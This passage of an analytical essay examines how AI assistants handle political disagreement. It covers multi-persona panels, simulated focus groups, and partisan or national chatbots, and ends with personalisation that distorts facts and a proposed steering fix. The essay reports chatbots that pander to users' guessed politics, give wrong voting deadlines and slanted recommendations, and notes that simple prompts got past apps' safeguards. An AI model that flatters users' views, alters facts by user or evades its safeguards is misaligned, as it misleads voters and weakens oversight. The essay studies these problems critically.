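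Giving every view the same space is also a choice about weighting. In the invented survey used earlier, 45% of residents wanted the minimum to rise faster and 10% wanted to abolish it. With one panel for each of the four views, the case for abolition would fill a quarter of the screen. This suits a user who wants to learn the arguments, but it would mislead one who wants to know how common each view is among residents. Printing each view's share of support next to its label would serve both users. The order of the panels matters too, and Ghosh and colleagues leave open whether the interface or the user should control it.

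Finally, someone has to choose the personas. Users may pick only those whose disagreement they find comfortable, while a company choosing for them would decide which views count as relevant. Ghosh and colleagues also imagine communities choosing personas together, as online game players work out which roles a team needs, but they say the users and feedback systems this requires don't exist yet.

*Perspectra* (unrelated to the collection of online arguments with the same name) is a tool for brainstorming research ideas that lets users choose which AI experts to consult. Its designers credit that choice with better critical thinking. They compared the tool with a plain group chat whose agents had the same literature search and database but lacked its deliberation features. Perspectra users therefore had more than a choice of experts, so the comparison can't show how much that choice contributed.

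### Simulated focus groups

A developer who wants varied personas needs somewhere to get them. Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2025), in *Plurals*, present a software library that builds simulated groups from three parts:

- An agent is a language model with a profile, a task and instructions for using what other agents write. The profile can come from the American National Election Studies, a long-running political survey. The software picks a real respondent, with odds weighted to match the US population, and turns that person's demographics and political answers into a persona.
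- A structure determines which agents see each other's answers. In an ensemble, the agents work separately. In a chain, each builds on earlier answers, and in a debate, two agents reply to each other. In a graph, the developer draws the connections and can give one persona more influence by sending its answer to more of the others.
- An optional moderator reads the answers and summarises them or selects from them.

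Suppose a developer wants comments on a proposed minimum-wage rise. She could create ten agents based on survey respondents in Washington State, send the answer of one agent, a simulated low-paid worker, to the other nine, and have a moderator list their objections. If she showed users the ten answers instead, she would have a multi-persona interface.

In three experiments, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked people which of two finished texts they preferred. A simulated group had helped to write one, and the other came from an ordinary prompt. The researchers didn't tell participants which was which.

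| Real participants | Text | What the simulated group did | Preferred over the ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 conservatives | Pitch for a solar panel company | Ten conservatives described what they would want, and a moderator wrote the pitch | 88% |
| 20 liberal parents | Description of a charter school | Three liberal parents criticised a draft, and another agent revised it | 69% |
| 20 liberals | Proposal for a homeless shelter in their own neighbourhood | Three liberals explained how a draft could appeal to them more, and another agent revised it | 66% |

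The solar pitch shows why simulating individuals can help. In earlier pilots, a model asked to write for conservatives produced very ideological pitches, such as ones stressing that a veteran had founded the company. When the model simulated specific conservatives and described what they would want as customers, it mentioned few ideological features. The added detail about each person seems to have reduced the model's stereotyping of the group.

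These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of seeing several personas at once, because every participant read single finished texts. Each text also targeted one political side, so the results measure how well the system appeals to a group, not whether it helps opposing groups understand each other. In the last two experiments, the winning text went through a round of criticism and revision that the ordinary text didn't. A model that criticised its own draft without any personas might have done as well. Ashkinaze and colleagues also acknowledge that a system this good at appealing to an audience can persuade that audience of harmful things.

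### Voices that differ only in tone

A smaller test in the same paper checked whether personas differ in more than name. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared personas built from many survey answers with personas given only an ideology, such as "You are a liberal." The detailed personas gave more varied responses in every comparison using Claude Sonnet and in 95% of those using GPT-4o. The researchers call this almost true by definition, since different prompts should produce different text. The result is still a reason not to expect real variety from panels defined only by a one-word label.

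Personas that write differently may still express the same opinions, though. In another test, agents told to favour either rational or emotional arguments debated ballot measures. Twenty crowdworkers compared pairs of their texts and identified the instruction correctly 89% of the time. A model can evidently maintain a difference in style that readers notice, so a developer who checks only whether users can tell the skeptic from the optimist could approve two personas that always recommend the same policy. To check for real disagreement, they would have to remove the labels and compare the recommendations and the reasons.

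The cheapest version of the design, in which one model writes every panel, may be the most prone to this. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li-Chun Lu and colleagues, in which a single agent that cycled through several roles produced less creative ideas than several agents responding to each other. They also cite Li and colleagues (2024), who found that models drift noticeably from an assigned persona within about eight turns. The panels may therefore disagree less as a conversation continues.

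### Invented spokespeople

A panel labelled "Somali restaurant worker" would probably seem more authoritative than one labelled "another view", even if no Somali restaurant worker contributed to it. The model may also portray such a worker badly. When AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models with Egyptian and American survey respondents, the models did worst at simulating people who were female, younger, less educated or of a lower social class. Several of those descriptions could fit a low-paid restaurant worker.

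Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that models may portray a group less well if it rarely appears in their training text, and that the survey behind their personas excludes non-citizens. A dishwasher without citizenship would have no survey respondent to represent her, even though the minimum wage affects her directly. The researchers recommend asking real members of a group whether a portrayal seems accurate. They did this with liberals and conservatives, who are easy to recruit and often discussed in American political writing, so their results may not hold for small minorities.

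Kirk and colleagues' simulated users give another reason for caution, because they matched real people as a group but often not individually. A persona that passes a check on group averages can still represent individuals poorly. It would be safer to label the argument than to invent a person who makes it. The label could be "A reason some restaurant workers give for a faster rise", with a link to something a real worker wrote. Users would lose the feeling of meeting somebody, but an invented persona shouldn't give them that feeling.

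### When all the voices agree

Several voices can also influence people simply by agreeing. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people (93 by another count in the paper) discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. The researchers used the same scripted arguments for everyone, so a single agent made all the points that groups of three or five divided among themselves.

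Participants gave their opinions on a six-point scale before and after talking to the agents. When the agents disagreed with them, people who talked to three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position on average, while people who talked to one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents were no more persuasive than three. Song and colleagues suggest that unanimous opposition from five agents felt like a threat to people's freedom to decide, so some of them resisted. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The number of agents significantly affected opinions on only one of the two topics, video games.

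When the agents agreed with the participant, adding agents didn't steadily make opinions more extreme. Opinions became more extreme by 0.25 points with one agent, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five. The shift was larger with five agents than with three, but the shift with one agent didn't differ significantly from either.

The evidence of social pressure is more consistent. One person in the single-agent group reported feeling pressure to agree, compared with four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One participant felt like "the odd one out", and another compared the agents to a high-school clique. When the topic was self-driving cars, average pressure to conform was 3.13 on a seven-point scale with one agent and 3.83 with five. Age may explain roughly a third of this gap, because the five-agent group was about seven years younger on average, and within that group,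 each year younger was associated with about 0.035 points more reported pressure.

Participants did not report treating the agents' agreement as better evidence. All three groups gave similar ratings of how much the agents' information had swayed them. Song and colleagues think people may see several agents as one system repeating itself. If so, people can feel group pressure from several agents even when they suspect the agents are a single system.

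A biased selection of personas can therefore influence users without extra arguments or false claims. A company that opposed a higher minimum wage could divide the usual objections among an economist, a café owner and a worried waiter, and users who disagreed might shift further toward its view than if one assistant had listed them all.

Ghosh and colleagues mention this danger, but they also cite Song and colleagues' experiment as support for showing users distinct perspectives, and describe its agents as having distinct stances. In fact, all the agents in a conversation took the same side, so the experiment can't show that diverse voices broaden anyone's opinions. Ghosh and colleagues also describe less-educated people as more susceptible, but Song and colleagues found no significant link between education and opinion change. Less-educated participants reported more pressure only when they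 talked to a single agent. In groups of people, a single dissenter can change how the others behave, and Song and colleagues propose testing AI groups with one dissenting agent. Such a test would be closer to the interface Ghosh and colleagues have in mind.

### Do people read the voices they disagree with?

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, tested personas that disagreed with each other. Each participant explored four controversial topics through a debate between several personas and another four with a search system that displayed evidence for and against. An eye tracker recorded how much attention participants gave to text that supported or challenged their beliefs. Participants reported their position and their confidence in it before and after each topic, and a final questionnaire measured their general tendency to favour information that confirms their beliefs.

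The debate had no significant advantage over balanced search in how much participants looked at opposing views or changed their beliefs. This was a demanding comparison because both systems show the user both sides. People using an ordinary chatbot might see only one side. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people using AI conversational search asked more one-sided questions than people using traditional search.

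The debate did help one group, people with a strong tendency towards confirmation bias. They generally looked less at opposing views, and the debate weakened that effect. A designer could offer the debate as an option without assuming that everyone needs it.

Attention is an imperfect measure here. The debates were conversational and contained less information than the search results, so participants may have looked at them for less time because there was less to read. Participants' comments support this explanation. Looking at an argument for longer also doesn't mean understanding it better, and the researchers' main measures of attention and belief don't show which system taught people more.

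Participants who were more familiar with a topic gave the opposing side less attention, and they lost interest when longer rounds of debate offered little of quality. The café owner has probably heard the usual arguments for a higher minimum wage many times. Another general paragraph from an optimist is unlikely to hold her attention, but a study of cafés like hers might.

Showing several personas is meant to make users think harder, but the extra effort can also be a burden. Song and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people felt overwhelmed or confused when agents gave them different information. The conversational format seems to make reading easier, as Shi and colleagues' participants reported, but it can do so by leaving things out. Ghosh and colleagues say users may also learn to predict the skeptic's objections and ignore them, though nobody knows how quickly. A practical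 compromise would be to give a short answer first and let users ask for the dissenting personas, though people with strong confirmation bias might never ask.

### Should the fact checker be a persona?

In the mock-up by Ghosh and colleagues, the Fact Checker has a panel like the other personas, so users can see it correct the others. But this layout also gives the statement that Seattle's minimum wage is $21.30 the same status as the optimist's hopes. If the skeptic gives the wrong rate and the Fact Checker corrects it, a user who dislikes being corrected may see the correction as a disagreement between two characters. Users could also hide the Fact Checker if the design lets them hide any persona.

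The alternative is to show one shared factual summary above all the personas' answers. For Seattle, it would give the current minimum wage, the yearly adjustment for inflation and the range of job estimates, with sources. The system would check every persona's answer against the summary before displaying it, rather than leave accuracy to one persona. The optimist and the skeptic could still argue about which end of the range is more likely, but neither could present its guess as settled or tell the café owner and the dishwasher different figures for the minimum wage.

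A mistake in a common summary would reach every user without any persona questioning it, and the summary's writer can present a contested claim as settled. Users may also skip the summary and read only the livelier personas below it. The personas should therefore be free to challenge the summary openly by citing evidence, and the summary should show where economists disagree.

There is some evidence that hearing opposing voices can help people get facts right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between AI systems or advice from a single AI. Those who saw the debate judged the claims more accurately, and their confidence matched their accuracy better, even if they held strong beliefs beforehand. The debaters relied mainly on evidence to persuade.

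But those participants were deciding whether a claim was true. Whether Seattle should raise its minimum wage depends on both facts and values, and a user who asks gets no sign that she should judge the fact checker's panel differently from the optimist's. The experiment also compared debate with a single adviser rather than with a common summary.

None of the experiments described here compared a fact-checking persona with a common summary, so the choice between them rests on argument for now. The summary seems the better default for settled facts, because users can't remove it by changing which personas appear, and everyone receives the same version.

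A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show supporters and opponents of a faster rise the same factual sentences, either in a fact checker's panel or in a summary at the top. They could then ask both groups for the current wage, the range of job estimates and how certain each answer is. The better layout would leave the two sides with more similar and more accurate answers. Researchers could also repeat the test with a deliberate error in the factual text to see which layout makes users more likely to catch it.

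## What happens when communities use separate assistants?

In all the designs so far, one company runs the assistant and decides which views it can express. A separate arena gives that decision to a community. The classic argument for separate arenas comes from the philosopher Nancy Fraser's 1990 essay *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, a critique of Jürgen Habermas. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, describe Habermas's public sphere as having two tracks. People talk freely on the informal track, which helps set the agenda for the formal track of courts and parliaments.

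Fraser objected that in an unequal society, a single informal track favours people who already have the words and confidence to use it. She argued that subordinated groups therefore need "parallel discursive arenas", where they can work out their interests before arguing for them to a wider audience. Her main example was the American feminist movement, which had its own journals, bookshops and conferences. Through these, women developed terms such as "sexual harassment" and then brought them into wider public debate.

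The Seattle question, "Should our city raise its minimum wage?", shows what a single public can miss. It assumes that the hourly rate is the main problem, but a dishwasher may suffer more from "clopening", restaurant workers' word for closing late at night and opening early the next morning. A balanced answer to the question could cover every view on wages and never mention shifts. If a restaurant workers' union ran an assistant built on its members' own accounts of their work, the union might notice the pattern and take a different proposal to the council.

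Fraser acknowledged that some separate arenas are hostile to democracy and equality. She also expected their members to return to the wider public and argue with everyone else. An assistant could help them prepare for that debate, but one that is too agreeable could keep them from ever joining it.

### When like-minded groups become more extreme

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warns of group polarisation, in which people who lean the same way tend to lean further after discussing a question together. They hear mostly arguments for their own side, want the group's approval, and become more confident when others agree. A dozen café owners who mildly oppose a faster rise could leave a meeting sure that it would ruin them, even if nobody had brought new evidence.

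Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie studied 63 residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in anonymous answers, and members of the same group disagreed less.

Experiments in Finland suggest that discussion rules can keep like-minded groups from polarising. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) had people discuss immigration in facilitated groups, some like-minded and some mixed. The like-minded groups did not polarise, and participants who opposed immigration became somewhat more tolerant. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) then had like-minded groups discuss the status of the Swedish language in Finland, some with a facilitator and rules and some without. Opinions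 became more extreme in the groups that talked freely but not in the facilitated ones.

A community's assistant could resemble the free discussions, giving union members one argument after another for what they already want, or it could do the facilitator's job, starting with the evidence and raising the objections of people who aren't there. But the Finnish facilitators were human, and members of a group can contradict each other. When someone is alone with an assistant, only the assistant can contradict them.

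A lone user can also become more one-sided through selective exposure, the habit of seeking information that fits one's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues' 2024 study found that people asked more one-sided questions in AI conversational search than in ordinary web search. In a second experiment, their questions became even more one-sided when the AI had an opinion that matched theirs. The sessions were short and the models are now old, but the concern remains current. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Rafael Batista, who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, warns that users may leave "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

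It isn't clear that people want separate assistants. The essay *AI's Political Architecture*, by a co-author of political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents did not seem to want an assistant that kept them in an echo chamber. But Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which users trusted and preferred overly agreeable models. Both findings could be right, since people can dislike the idea of an echo chamber and still enjoy one they don't recognise.

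### Assistants sold on a political identity

Some companies already market their assistants as politically different from others. According to Fox News, Elon Musk and X promoted Grok 4.20 as the least "politically correct" platform, and Gab advertises Arya as conservative. Their customers have grounds to complain about other assistants. In a study by Westwood, Grimmer and their co-author, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Democrats also saw this slant, but thought it was milder.

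The products haven't reliably matched their advertising. Grok gave only right-leaning arguments in 33% of its answers in the Washington Post's test, and Arya did so in 3%, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. Grok's views mirror those of other leading models, according to PsyPost's headline about another study.

Grok's apparent politics have also varied a great deal:

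- In November 2024, according to Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Points Out That Elon Musk’s “Anti-Woke” Grok AI Seems to...*, OpenAI's chief executive got Grok to name Harris as the better president. Musk replied with screenshots of Grok refusing to choose.
- In July 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that new internal instructions told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased.
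- The American raters, who judged models released up to late summer 2025, nevertheless found Grok the most left-wing of all.
- On election day in November 2025, a conservative outlet complained that Grok was recommending Democrats to people who uploaded sample ballots. PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025) relies partly on other people's screenshots, and its own reporter got no specific recommendation for Virginia.
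- In October 2026, researchers found Grok recommending Republicans in 92% of its answers about US elections.

These tests used different versions and different questions, and some were only screenshots, so they don't establish a trend. They do show that customers can't rely much on an assistant's political label. People who chose Grok for its politics got whatever politics the current version had. They had no say in the next version, unlike Fraser's feminists, who argued with each other about what to believe.

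### Two assistants and nearly 500 races

Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, ran the October 2026 comparison. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, the researchers asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. They instructed the models to name one candidate without hedging. GPT chose Democrats in 97% of its answers, and the two models picked the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

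That overlap is about what chance would produce. If every race had one Democrat and one Republican, and each model made its exceptions at random, the models would agree in 0.92 × 0.03 + 0.08 × 0.97 ≈ 10.5% of races. So there is little sign that strong or weak candidates led the models to agree, although Parikh found Grok more willing to back a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal.

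Most voters would not have seen these answers. The researchers used the developer interface, but the ChatGPT and Grok consumer apps refused the same direct question. ChatGPT also told a West Virginia voter interviewed by NPR that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by his own criteria. OpenAI called the app's refusal significant because most people use the app. Parikh replied that simple prompts got past the apps' safeguards and produced largely the same recommendations. He also expects the bias to show up in more general conversations, such as those about which issues matter most.

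The models used different sources. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, posts on X in 41% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Grok also cited nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and OpenAI has content partnerships with the last three. GPT searched more often for positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican, while Grok was more likely to search for both.

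To find out how much the searches mattered, Parikh switched them off for 30 of the races and gave the models the candidates' names:

| Model, without web search | Chose the Democrat | Chose the Republican | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| Grok | 3 | 0 | 27 |

Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is already in the model, and that Grok's comes from its search terms and sources. The first conclusion looks sound, even with only 30 races. The second needs a qualification, because something in Grok's training or instructions makes it search for crime rather than healthcare. A value judgement about which issues matter can determine what evidence the model finds, and its recommendation then seems to the user to follow from that evidence.

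Few people ask for this kind of advice so far. In a Pew survey cited by IBTimes UK, 8% of US adults had used chatbots for election information, and 40% of those users wanted help with choosing, or about 3% of all adults. The number could grow quickly. In a February 2026 poll cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), 39% of US voters said they were at least somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections.

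### National and language models

Other assistants differ by country or language. The widest comparison is by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, which a journal published in 2026. They tested 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East on 3,991 political figures, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. The test had two steps:

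1. The researchers asked a model to describe a person, for example with "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They gave no hint that they were interested in opinions.
2. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

They also tagged each figure with the causes that person supported or opposed, such as equality or nationalisation, and averaged the ratings for each tag. The largest difference between the models' profiles ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Google's Gemini was far to the progressive side, and two Arabic-oriented models, Jais and Silma, were at the opposite extreme. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was a progressive outlier when prompted in French or Spanish.

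The language of the question mattered about as much as the model's home region, and the two effects added up. American models prompted in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models prompted in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country also differed. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism while Gemini favoured progressive values, and that Alibaba's Qwen was more internationally oriented than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. Americans later rated Grok the most left-wing model, so a model's position can depend heavily on how researchers measure it.

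A weakness of the study's second step is that each model rated its own text, so two models could write the same description of Snowden and score it differently. The ratings also can't show whether the models disagreed about facts, because two accurate biographies can leave opposite impressions by focusing on different years of a person's life. Buyl and colleagues checked that the descriptions broadly matched Wikipedia's summaries, but this mainly rules out mistaken identity and gross ignorance.

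The same assistant can also give different facts in different languages. Ghosh and colleagues cite Urman and Makhortykh's 2025 study of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, which found that Bard declined questions about Putin in Russian but answered them in English. It also gave more false information about the Russian regime in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. A Russian speaker and an English speaker in the same city could therefore have received different facts.

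A national model also doesn't necessarily represent the country's minorities. A company in the United Arab Emirates built Jais, and it would be odd to treat its answers as the views of every Arabic speaker. The models from Arab countries gave relatively negative answers about figures tagged with support for minority groups and equality. A local model could give less favorable answers about a religious minority in the region than a foreign one would. Training would still favor a majority, but it would be the majority within the community.

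Tijl De Bie, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". He compares assistants to newspapers and argues that regulators should prevent monopolies rather than enforce neutrality. The comparison is imperfect because an assistant's answers are private and may differ from one user to the next, whereas anyone can buy a rival's newspaper and reply to it.

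### Who chose the separation?

Separate assistants can look alike on screen and still have very different origins.

| Assistant | Who sets its values? | Who picks its sources? | Does the user know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A union's assistant for its members | The members | The members | Yes |
| A partisan product | The company | The company | The label, but rarely the details |
| An assistant that guesses the user's politics | The company, through a profile | The company, through a profile | Often not |

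Fraser's argument most clearly supports the union's assistant, because union members can dispute the assistant's values at a meeting, and a member who dislikes the result can ask another assistant the same question. Members still need protection from their own leaders, because a union official who could secretly edit the assistant's instructions could make it leave dissenters in the kitchen out of its answers.

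A partisan product gives users a choice of vendor, which has some value for those who feel that the default misrepresents them, but it doesn't let them write its rules. Ghosh and colleagues point out that game players have more control, because groups of like-minded players modify online games and agree on rules for their own version of the game world.

An assistant that guesses the user's politics offers neither kind of control. *AI Pandering* (2026), a preprint, audited ChatGPT and Grok by having language models play users with different politics and discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with them. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots still adapted to it. A real user whose politics the assistant guesses has joined no community and may think everyone gets the same answer.

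Joshi (2024), in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, calls this a "filter bubble of one". She argues that companies have little reason to prevent it, since users like assistants that agree with them. Regulators would struggle to check for it because the conversations are intimate and the user helps to shape them. She therefore expects that users will have to demand disagreement themselves, but they can't do so if they don't know that the assistant is adapting to them.

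### Separate values without separate facts

Communities can use separate assistants that rely on the same facts. For example, a union's assistant could put low pay first and still take its facts about the minimum wage from the same records as a café owners' assistant.

Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide that drew on Ballotpedia's nonpartisan data and was tested during the 2024 US election in an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Compared with another group of prospective voters, those who used the guide chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences and reported less hostility to the other party. They also rated the guide as accurate and unbiased, though their ratings can't establish that it was. The results suggest that people can reach different conclusions from shared evidence without disliking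 each other more.

Assistants from different companies currently give different factual answers even on matters with no political content. In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots real voters' questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that on voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. For a district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Members of a community that relied on Claude for those dates could have registered too late and lost their votes.

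Anthropic objected that testing through the developer interface may have left out some of Claude's safeguards. The researchers replied that a separate comparison with the web version gave similar results, so the interface probably made little difference to Claude's factual errors. In Convovo's test, by contrast, the apps refused a question that the developer interface answered.

Requiring identical sources would go too far, because separate arenas also produce evidence, and official records often miss what a subordinated group knows about its own life. If the union's assistant collected hundreds of accounts of clopening, the city would have new information. The members' assistant should be free to use these accounts, provided that the union publishes them in a form that protects the workers and that others can check. The union should also give its members the outside evidence that contradicts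 their claims. Otherwise they will arrive at the council with claims that nobody else can assess and no answer to the objections.

### Can a small community afford its own model?

Most small communities can't train a model from scratch, but adapting an existing one can be cheap. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one). Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters, like Teuken, and trains on a chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour.

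| Job | Text | Chip time | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from nothing | 4 trillion tokens | about 117,000 hours | about $350,000 |
| Adapt an existing model | 100 million tokens | about 3 hours | about $9 |

These figures leave out failed attempts, staff and the work of preparing the text. Even 100 million tokens is about 75 million words, so each person in a community of 20,000 would have to contribute about 3,750 words. Teaching a model a community's values can take much less text than teaching it a language, so a union whose members speak English is far better placed than the speakers of a language with few written texts. Goldberg and colleagues note that minority-language speakers already have less access to digital technology.

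A 7-billion-parameter model is also much weaker than the best assistants. Silma has 9 billion parameters, while the largest model with a published size in Buyl and colleagues' study had 405 billion. A community that uses its own small model may get answers in its own terms, but those answers may be wrong more often. Members who need help with a tax form will probably go back to the big company's assistant and ask it their political questions too.

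The alternative is to use an existing strong model and change its instructions and sources. Convovo's test without web search suggests this would work better with some models than others. Grok declined to choose in 27 of the 30 races, so its picks seem to depend heavily on what it searches for. GPT chose Democrats in 24 of them without any sources, so a conservative community that gave it different sources might change its picks very little.

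Communities that can retrain an open model have a better chance of avoiding the original company's slant. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training and reports that the language of the prompt amplifies it. If other kinds of bias also come from post-training, a community could avoid much of the slant by starting from a model that has only been through pretraining and doing the post-training itself. But it would also have to replace the company's work on helpfulness and safety.

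*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles that Anthropic then used to train a model. That group represented a whole country and relied on a company to train the model. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, is closer to Fraser's idea. It built speech recognition for the Māori language from volunteers' recordings and kept control of the data, though speech recognition is a much narrower task than answering questions.

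Most communities that run their own assistant will probably spend more on staff time than on computer chips. Goldberg and colleagues found that the main expense of online tools for large public discussions is the staff who recruit participants, run the discussion and interpret the results. Hosting even free software can be too expensive for some organisations, and rules or worries about sending data abroad may oblige them to host it themselves. A union that wants its own assistant would have to repeat the staff work whenever its members changed their minds or a better model came out. Several small unions could share a model and a technical team while each wrote its own values. Sharing them would also make it easier to keep the unions' facts the same.

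## Does adapting to the user change the facts, and can that be prevented?

Even unions that share one model could get different answers to the same factual question, because the model's answer can depend on who seems to be asking. If the dishwasher and the café owner both ask for Seattle's minimum wage and only one gets the current figure, the assistant has violated factual invariance, the requirement that it make the same factual claims regardless of who is asking or which persona it uses. Neither user would notice, since each sees only one answer.

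### Why accuracy is not enough

To measure factual invariance, researchers choose questions whose correct answers are the same for everyone, put each one to the assistant under many user profiles, and compare the answers. They need at least two numbers:

accuracy(u) = share of questions the assistant answers correctly for user u

agreement(u, v) = share of questions on which users u and v get the same answer

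Suppose the dishwasher and the café owner each ask the same 1,000 questions, and the assistant gets 90% right for both. Each gets 100 wrong answers, but how often their answers conflict depends on which questions the assistant gets wrong for each of them.

| Where the errors fall | Accuracy for each user | Questions with conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions, same wrong answers | 90% | 0 |
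| Same questions, different wrong answers | 90% | 100 |
| At random | 90% | 180 to 190 |
| Entirely different questions | 90% | 200 |

In the last row, one user gets a true answer and the other a false one on a fifth of all questions, yet comparing their accuracy would show no difference. Agreement can't replace accuracy as a measure either, because an assistant that wrongly told everyone the minimum wage was $15 would score perfectly on agreement.

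Some conflicts have nothing to do with the user, since a model can give the same person different answers to the same question. If the answers the dishwasher gets conflict on 60 questions when she repeats the test, then only about 140 of the 200 conflicts are a sign of adaptation.

Averages can also hide errors that affect a small group. If 95 of 100 profiles get the right wage and five get the same wrong one, 475 of the 4,950 possible pairs conflict. Average agreement is still about 90%, although the assistant misled all five. Researchers should therefore also report results for the worst-served group. They should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a user who gets a wrong answer, unlike one who gets no answer, has no reason to look elsewhere.

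### When a user's history replaces a fact

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can draw on a user's earlier conversations. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where this makes a model get facts wrong. It counts an error as personalisation-induced if the model answers correctly without the user's history and incorrectly with it. For example, a user who once mentioned a job that paid $15 an hour might later ask for Seattle's minimum wage. If the assistant answers $15 with her history but gives the correct figure of $21.30 without it, the error is personalisation-induced.

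Their test set, PFQABench, has 500 users with long conversation histories. Each user has one personal question, which the model can answer only from the history, and one factual question, which it should answer without using the history. The researchers chose factual questions that resembled something the user had discussed but couldn't be answered from the history, so the test measures how models handle hard cases, not how often ordinary users are misled.

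Researchers tested three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and four ways of adding the user's history to the prompt. Some retrieve relevant conversations and others summarise the user in a profile. Factual accuracy was between 9% and 40%, and with retrieved conversations it fell further as the researchers included more of the history.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because the prompt for retrieved conversations told the model to answer "based on the relevant chat history" even when the question was about the world. A model that obeyed would look for the answer in the wrong place. A commercial assistant with better instructions might do much better, though the experiment shows that a careless prompt can do a lot of damage.

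Sun and colleagues explain the errors by what happens inside the model. Let h be its internal activity on a question without the history, and h′ its activity with the history. The difference is the shift that personalisation causes:

v = h′ − h

The researchers argue that this shift changes the facts in an answer, not just things like tone, because it overlaps with the directions the model uses to represent facts. To test this, they measured the probability the model gave to the words of the correct answer at each layer, or successive stage of its computation. On factual questions that the model got wrong because of the history, the history lowered this probability from the middle layers onwards. On personal questions, it raised the probability in the later layers. These results help locate the problem, but they don't show that overlap is the only cause. The researchers had also picked these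 examples because the history changed the answer, so some disturbance was bound to appear.

### Do people learn less from a personalised assistant?

Sun and colleagues studied this question with simulated learners, using two small models as students and four larger models as teachers. They removed questions that a student could already answer, sampled 100 of the rest, and let each student ask follow-up questions until it reported that it understood. The student then answered the original question using only the conversation.

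Students of personalised teachers were 10.5% less accurate on average than students of standard teachers. The difference across the eight student-teacher pairs was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016).

But the two kinds of teacher had different instructions. The standard teacher had to explain the answer in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalised teacher had to answer concisely from the chat history. A student might therefore learn less from the personalised teacher even if the history did no harm. The students were also language models, whereas a person might question an odd answer or check it elsewhere. I would treat the experiment as a reason to run a study with people, not as an estimate of how much less they would learn.

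### Switching the history off

The same researchers propose a repair called Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS). It tries to remove the influence of the history only when that influence does harm:

1. The researchers find the layer where the history most changes the probability of the correct answer.
2. They train a small classifier on the model's activity at that layer. It learns to tell factual questions that the history spoiled from personal questions that needed the history. For a new question, it estimates the probability p that the history is interfering.
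3. As the model writes its answer, the system adjusts the activity at that layer according to p.

The adjustment comes in three versions. Hard steering subtracts the whole shift v if p reaches a threshold τ, which returns the activity to what it would have been without the history. Soft steering always makes a partial adjustment:

new activity = h′ + γ(p − 0.5) · s

Here s points from the typical activity on personal questions towards the typical activity on factual ones, and γ sets the strength. With γ = 3, the system adds 1.2 times s when p = 0.9 and subtracts 0.9 times s when p = 0.2. Subtracting s makes the model rely more on the history. Mixed steering uses the soft adjustment below the threshold and the hard one above it.

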